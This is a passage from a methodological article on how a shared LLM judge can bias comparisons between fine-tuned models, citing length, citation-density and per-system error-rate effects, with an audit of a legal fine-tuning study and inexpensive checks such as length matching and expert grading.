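The last pair is nearly tied. The other two differ by amounts that a study of fine-tuning methods might report as a finding. The estimates are rough because the judge scored medical answers criterion by criterion and the reference was a panel of language models, including a larger Qwen model. Any errors that the panel shares with Qwen 3 30B don't show up in these figures.

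*Teaching and Evaluating LLMs to Reason About Polymer Design Related Tasks* (2026) also found that a judge's errors cancel for some pairs of systems but not for others. On a five-point scale, the judge scored answers by a Claude Sonnet model 0.23 points lower than people did, and answers by a fine-tuned Phi-4 model 0.21 points lower. It scored answers by GPT-4o 0.21 points higher than people did. The errors for Claude and Phi-4 are almost equal, so the judge's comparison of those two is off by only 0.02 points. Its comparison of Phi-4 and GPT-4o is off by 0.42 points in GPT-4o's favour.

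Length is probably not the reason. In the paper's length analysis, which covered the fine-tuned Phi-4 model, a fine-tuned Qwen model and GPT-5, the correlation between length and score was at most 0.15. GPT-5's answers were two to four times as long as those of the tuned models but didn't score higher for it. A judge can therefore treat systems differently even when length, the most obvious feature of their answers, has little effect on the scores.

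### Fine-tuning changes more than quality

The closest published parallel to the fine-tuning study comes from financial regulation. In *FinRegQA-EU*, Rakhmasari, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model on questions that banks and other firms had put to two European regulators. They compared supervised fine-tuning with DPO and two DPO variants meant to be more robust, Dr. DPO and GRPO. Given the regulator's official answer, three judges from different developers scored each generated answer from 1 to 5 on accuracy, completeness, topic coherence and citation quality.

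Ordinary software also compared the citations in each answer with those in the official one. Its F1 score combines the share of the answer's citations that match with the share of the official citations that the answer includes. These are the results on 100 new questions:

| Method | Judges' score | Citation F1 | Citations per answer | Words per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 2.281 | 0.181 | 5.11 | 300 |
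| DPO | 2.085 | 0.229 | 1.59 | 237 |
| Dr. DPO | 2.074 | 0.223 | 1.93 | 223 |
| GRPO | 2.056 | 0.229 | 1.79 | 200 |

The judges ranked supervised fine-tuning first among the four methods, but it came last in the citation check. Its answers were the longest and contained about three times as many citations as the others. Rakhmasari and colleagues conclude that the judges mistook a dense list of citations for good support. Using the same judges and prompts for all four methods couldn't cancel a preference for citations, because one method produced so many more of them.

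Two details weaken the conclusion a little. The software counts a citation as wrong if it isn't in the official answer, even if it is real and relevant, so a low F1 doesn't prove that a model invented its sources. The paper also attributes supervised fine-tuning's advantage almost entirely to citation quality, but by its own figures citation quality accounts for only 44% of the lead over DPO. Most of the rest comes from completeness and coherence, and longer answers may really be more complete. Accuracy contributes almost nothing, because all four methods had accuracy scores between 1.59 and 1.61. These scores are so close to the bottom of the scale that real differences in accuracy may not show.

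The three judges had also scored the candidate training answers, and Rakhmasari and colleagues kept only pairs in which all three scored the same answer higher. A method that closely imitates the preferred answers therefore learns to produce what these particular judges score highly. On answers by two larger models, the Qwen and GLM judges' scores for citation quality agreed barely more than chance, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.014, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

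Different fine-tuning methods can produce answers of similar length. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) compares a base model with two fine-tuned versions. Supervised fine-tuning made the answers longer on 79% of prompts, and supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO did so on 89%, but the two versions averaged 339 and 335 words. A length bias would distort a comparison of either version with the base model but largely cancel in a comparison between the two.

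### When verdicts are only right or wrong

For right-or-wrong verdicts, Youden's J plays the role of b. If the judge accepts the same share of correct answers from both systems, and also the same share of wrong answers, then:

judged gap = J × true gap

With a J of 0.6, a true lead of 10 percentage points appears as a lead of 6 points. The judge still ranks the two systems correctly as long as J is above zero. The formula doesn't hold if the judge accepts one system's correct answers more readily than the other's.

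Fiedler tested this with multiple-choice questions, for which the correct answers are known. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered the questions and wrote out their reasoning. The judge saw this reasoning without the final answer letter and decided whether it led to the correct answer. The table gives Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's, so 0.01 is one percentage point:

| Subject | Judge | True gap | Judged gap | 95% interval |
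|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Mistral Large | +0.048 | −0.127 | −0.173 to −0.079 |
| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | +0.048 | −0.115 | −0.165 to −0.063 |
| Mathematics | Mistral Large | +0.003 | −0.046 | −0.078 to −0.016 |
| Mathematics | Gemma 4 31B | +0.003 | −0.038 | −0.070 to −0.007 |
| Law | Mistral Large | +0.026 | +0.025 | −0.014 to +0.064 |
| Law | Gemma 4 31B | +0.026 | −0.040 | −0.083 to +0.005 |

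In biology, Gemma was almost 5 points better, but both judges put Qwen more than 11 points ahead. In mathematics, the two models were practically equal, but both judges gave Qwen a significant lead. Checking the result with a judge from a different developer would have confirmed the mistake both times. A judge's preference for its own model family can't explain these mistakes, because the Gemma judge underrated the Gemma model.

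The judges accepted correct answers from the two models at very different rates. Fiedler set aside a third of the questions to measure the judges' error rates. On the biology questions in that third, Mistral Large accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma's. It also accepted most of the wrong answers from both models. Its J was 0.38 for Qwen and 0.09 for Gemma, so its verdicts on Gemma's answers were barely better than chance.

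Some of the judges' apparent error may come from a mismatch in the test. The judges assessed the reasoning, while true accuracy depends only on the final letter. If Gemma more often reached the right letter by faulty or incomplete reasoning, the judges were partly right to reject its answers, but they would then have measured reasoning quality when the comparison was about accuracy. The same problem can arise when a judge scores legal answers for clarity and completeness as well as correctness.

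Fiedler attributes Mistral Large's accurate estimate of the gap between Gemma and Qwen in law to luck. The judge estimated that Gemma was right 72.3% of the time and Qwen 69.8%, when the true figures were 33.4% and 30.8%. Both estimates were about 39 points too high, so the errors almost cancelled in the comparison. Mistral Large's J was only about 0.16 in law, so if its error rates had been the same for both models, it would have reported a gap of about 0.4 points instead of the true 2.6. It reported 2.5 because its error rates differed slightly between the models, which widened the gap. The second judge had a much higher J but still ranked the models in the wrong order, although its interval includes zero.

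### Why sharing one correction made things worse

A team can grade a sample of answers by hand and use those grades to correct the judge's scores. To save money, it might grade only its existing model's answers and apply the same correction to a new model. Fiedler simulated this by estimating the judge's error rates from Qwen's answers, with the answer key in place of human grades, and using those rates for both models.

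When both systems share one set of error rates, the Rogan-Gladen correction simplifies to dividing the judged gap by J. In biology, with Mistral Large as the judge, the corrected gap is −0.127 / 0.38, or about −0.33. That puts Qwen 33 points ahead (interval 19 to 49 points), although Gemma was actually 5 points better. In mathematics, the same correction changed the gap from −0.046 to −0.089.

Dividing by J correctly undoes shrinkage, but it can't restore the right order, because dividing by a positive number doesn't change the sign. The sign was wrong because the judge graded Gemma's correct answers more harshly, and the division magnified that error too.

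Separate samples for the two models worked better. With these, PPI++ estimated Gemma's lead in biology at 14 to 15 points when Mistral Large was the judge. This estimate had the right direction but was about three times the true gap. In mathematics, PPI++ estimated a gap of about −1 point, with an interval that included zero.

Fiedler recommends reporting J for each system, with an interval for the difference. A large difference, as in biology, is a clear warning that a shared correction may mislead, but a small or uncertain difference doesn't rule this out. In mathematics with Mistral Large, the interval ran from −0.25 to +0.02, which includes zero, yet the shared correction still produced a confident wrong result.

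### When a relative result deserves trust

A comparison based on a shared judge is trustworthy if five conditions hold:

- The judge, prompt and settings are the same for every system, and the judge doesn't know which system wrote an answer.
- The judge's scores rise clearly with quality on this kind of question and don't pile up at either end of the scale.
- The features that the judge rewards are about equally common in all the systems' answers.
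- Expert grades show that the judge's average error is about the same for each system.
- The gap is larger than both its paired confidence interval and any bias that could plausibly remain.

The first condition is the easiest to meet, and researchers often rely on it alone. Using one judge with one prompt makes a, b and c the same for every system, but the answers can still differ in length, formatting quality and similarity to the reference. The other conditions are needed to keep those differences from making the comparison unfair.

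Some comparisons don't need to meet all five conditions perfectly. If one system leads by 20 points, a bias of 2 points wouldn't change which system is ahead, so checking for it isn't worth a lawyer's time.

### Auditing the fine-tuning study

Applied to the law and security scores in the fine-tuning study, these conditions lead to a mixed result:

| Requirement | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Blind judge and fixed settings | Met | The judge sees no method, budget or model name, and its settings don't change |
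| No advantage for imitating the references | Unmet | The training answers and references come from the same datasets |
| Similar length and style across methods and budgets | Unreported | The paper gives no answer lengths or measures of style |
| No candidate from the judge's own family | Met | The published law and security plots include only versions of Llama-3.1-8B |
| A judge with the necessary legal competence | Unreported | The paper includes no test of the judge on legal answers |
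| Expert grades for a sample from each method | Unmet | The paper reports no expert grades |

Resemblance to the references is probably the most serious of these problems, because some methods push a model harder than others to imitate the dataset's answers. Supervised fine-tuning does so most directly, and more training brings the model closer to those answers in length, vocabulary and structure. The difference in resemblance between the compared models may therefore change with both the method and the training budget.

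The direction of the resulting bias is harder to predict. If the judge rewards resemblance to the reference, supervised fine-tuning gains. If it prefers long answers with headings and bullet points, a method that preserves the base model's usual style may gain instead. The two effects could also offset each other at one budget but not at another, and the difference between budgets would then look like a real effect of training.

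The comparison between supervised fine-tuning and inoculation prompting is probably the least affected by the judge's errors. Vennemeyer and colleagues describe inoculation prompting as much like supervised fine-tuning, but with some of the training prompts changed. Models trained in these two ways should therefore write in a similar style, and any bias the judge has toward that style should mostly cancel. This is a guess until someone compares the models' answers.

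A judge's preference for models from its own family is less of a concern. The study fine-tunes two Qwen models but reports their capability only in school mathematics, which is scored by accuracy without a judge. A future version that scored Qwen and Llama models on law would need to check for this preference. In Pombal and colleagues' study, the Qwen 3 30B judge wrongly accepted unmet criteria only slightly more often for related models than for unrelated ones, by a ratio of 1.05 on HealthBench and 1.15 on LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark.

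Other evidence suggests that this preference depends on the judge and on how one measures it. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Qwen 3.8 27B ranked its own medical answers about a third of a place too high but showed no bias when it scored them. The larger Qwen 3.5 122B showed bias in both ranking and scoring. *Play Favorites* (2025) uses a regression to separate a judge's preference for its own model family from answer quality as rated by humans. It finds that GPT and Claude judges substantially favor their own families, while Llama 3 8B is, if anything, too harsh on its own answers.

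The judge's legal competence is uncertain, but what is very probably the same model graded German law exams little better than chance in the study by Al Zubaer and colleagues. If the judge's b is also close to zero on the fine-tuning study's legal questions, the gaps between methods mostly reflect style and noise.

A low b is especially misleading when a study concludes that two methods are equally good. Vennemeyer and colleagues recommend inoculation prompting partly because it keeps capability about as high as supervised fine-tuning does. A judge that gives good and bad legal answers similar scores would also score the two methods similarly, whether or not they were equally capable. The mathematics results support the recommendation better because they don't depend on a judge.

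A low b also distorts plots of vulnerability against capability. If the judge shrinks every gain in legal ability to 60% of its true size, the curve looks about 1.7 times as steep, because each increase in vulnerability appears to come with a smaller gain. The distortion is the same for all methods if the judge treats them alike, but the slope in law can't be compared with the slope in mathematics.

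Errors in the legal and security scores don't affect the study's main safety findings, because Vennemeyer and colleagues measure the success of attacks with a separate classifier from the StrongREJECT benchmark. However, that classifier is also a shared automatic scorer. If one method made harmful answers vaguer or more formal, the classifier might recognise them less often, and that error wouldn't cancel either.

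### Cheap checks

The first check costs nothing beyond a word count. One can compare two methods only on questions for which their answers have similar lengths. *MeditronFO* (2026) did this for several medical models, comparing each with the model from which it was fine-tuned. With Gemma-4-31B as the judge, the share of questions won by the fine-tuned model changed as follows:

| Base model | All questions | Answers of similar length |
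|---|---|---|
| Apertus-70B | 89.1% | 85.8% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 73.1% | 69.8% |
| OLMo-2-32B | 82.3% | 74.0% |
| Apertus-8B | 75.3% | 59.5% |
| EuroLLM-22B | 59.0% | 45.5% |

The first two results hardly depend on length. For EuroLLM, the fine-tuned version goes from winning most comparisons to losing most of them.

Matching answers by length discards data and can remove a real improvement. If only 40 of 200 questions have answers of similar length, an interval of ±1.9 points grows to about ±4.3. A model may also write longer answers when it covers more of the relevant law. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* says of its own results that length may be part of what the training was supposed to achieve. A lead that disappears after matching therefore needs a closer look, but its disappearance doesn't prove it was false.

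Researchers can estimate c directly by editing answers and scoring them again, as in the bias tests described earlier. For example, they could add 100 words of harmless repetition to 50 legal answers and measure the rise in the average score. If it rises by 1.5 points and two methods' answers differ in length by 150 words, length accounts for roughly 2.25 points of the gap between the methods' scores.

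The researcher can also use the same 50 answers to test b by reversing one decisive legal point in each, such as whether a deadline has passed, and leaving everything else unchanged. If the score barely falls, the judge isn't responding to the decisive point. These edits are a harder test than the control answers in *GPBam*, which were either perfect or obviously useless.

Rescoring the answers with a judge from another developer is also inexpensive, but the two judges may share an error, as Fiedler's judges did in biology and mathematics. In Han and Kim's study, all five judges rated systems from Mistral and Alibaba lower than the human voters did, so replacing one of those judges with another would not have revealed the problem.

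Expert grading is the only one of these checks that measures the error in the comparison itself. For the fine-tuning study, it could start with the two methods that matter most for the conclusion, such as supervised fine-tuning and inoculation prompting at the largest budget. In a blind review, lawyers would grade both methods' answers to the same randomly chosen questions. Subtracting the lawyers' score gap between the methods from the judge's gap on each question, then averaging the results, gives the bias in the comparison.

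Grading both answers to 50 questions takes one lawyer about 17 hours at ten minutes per answer. If the difference between the judge's and the expert's scores has a standard deviation of 12 points for each answer, and the errors on the two answers are independent, the bias estimate has an interval of about ±4.8 points. That is precise enough to detect an error as large as those in Fiedler's biology test, but not to confirm a 2-point lead. Narrowing the interval to ±2 points would require about 280 questions and more than 90 hours of grading.
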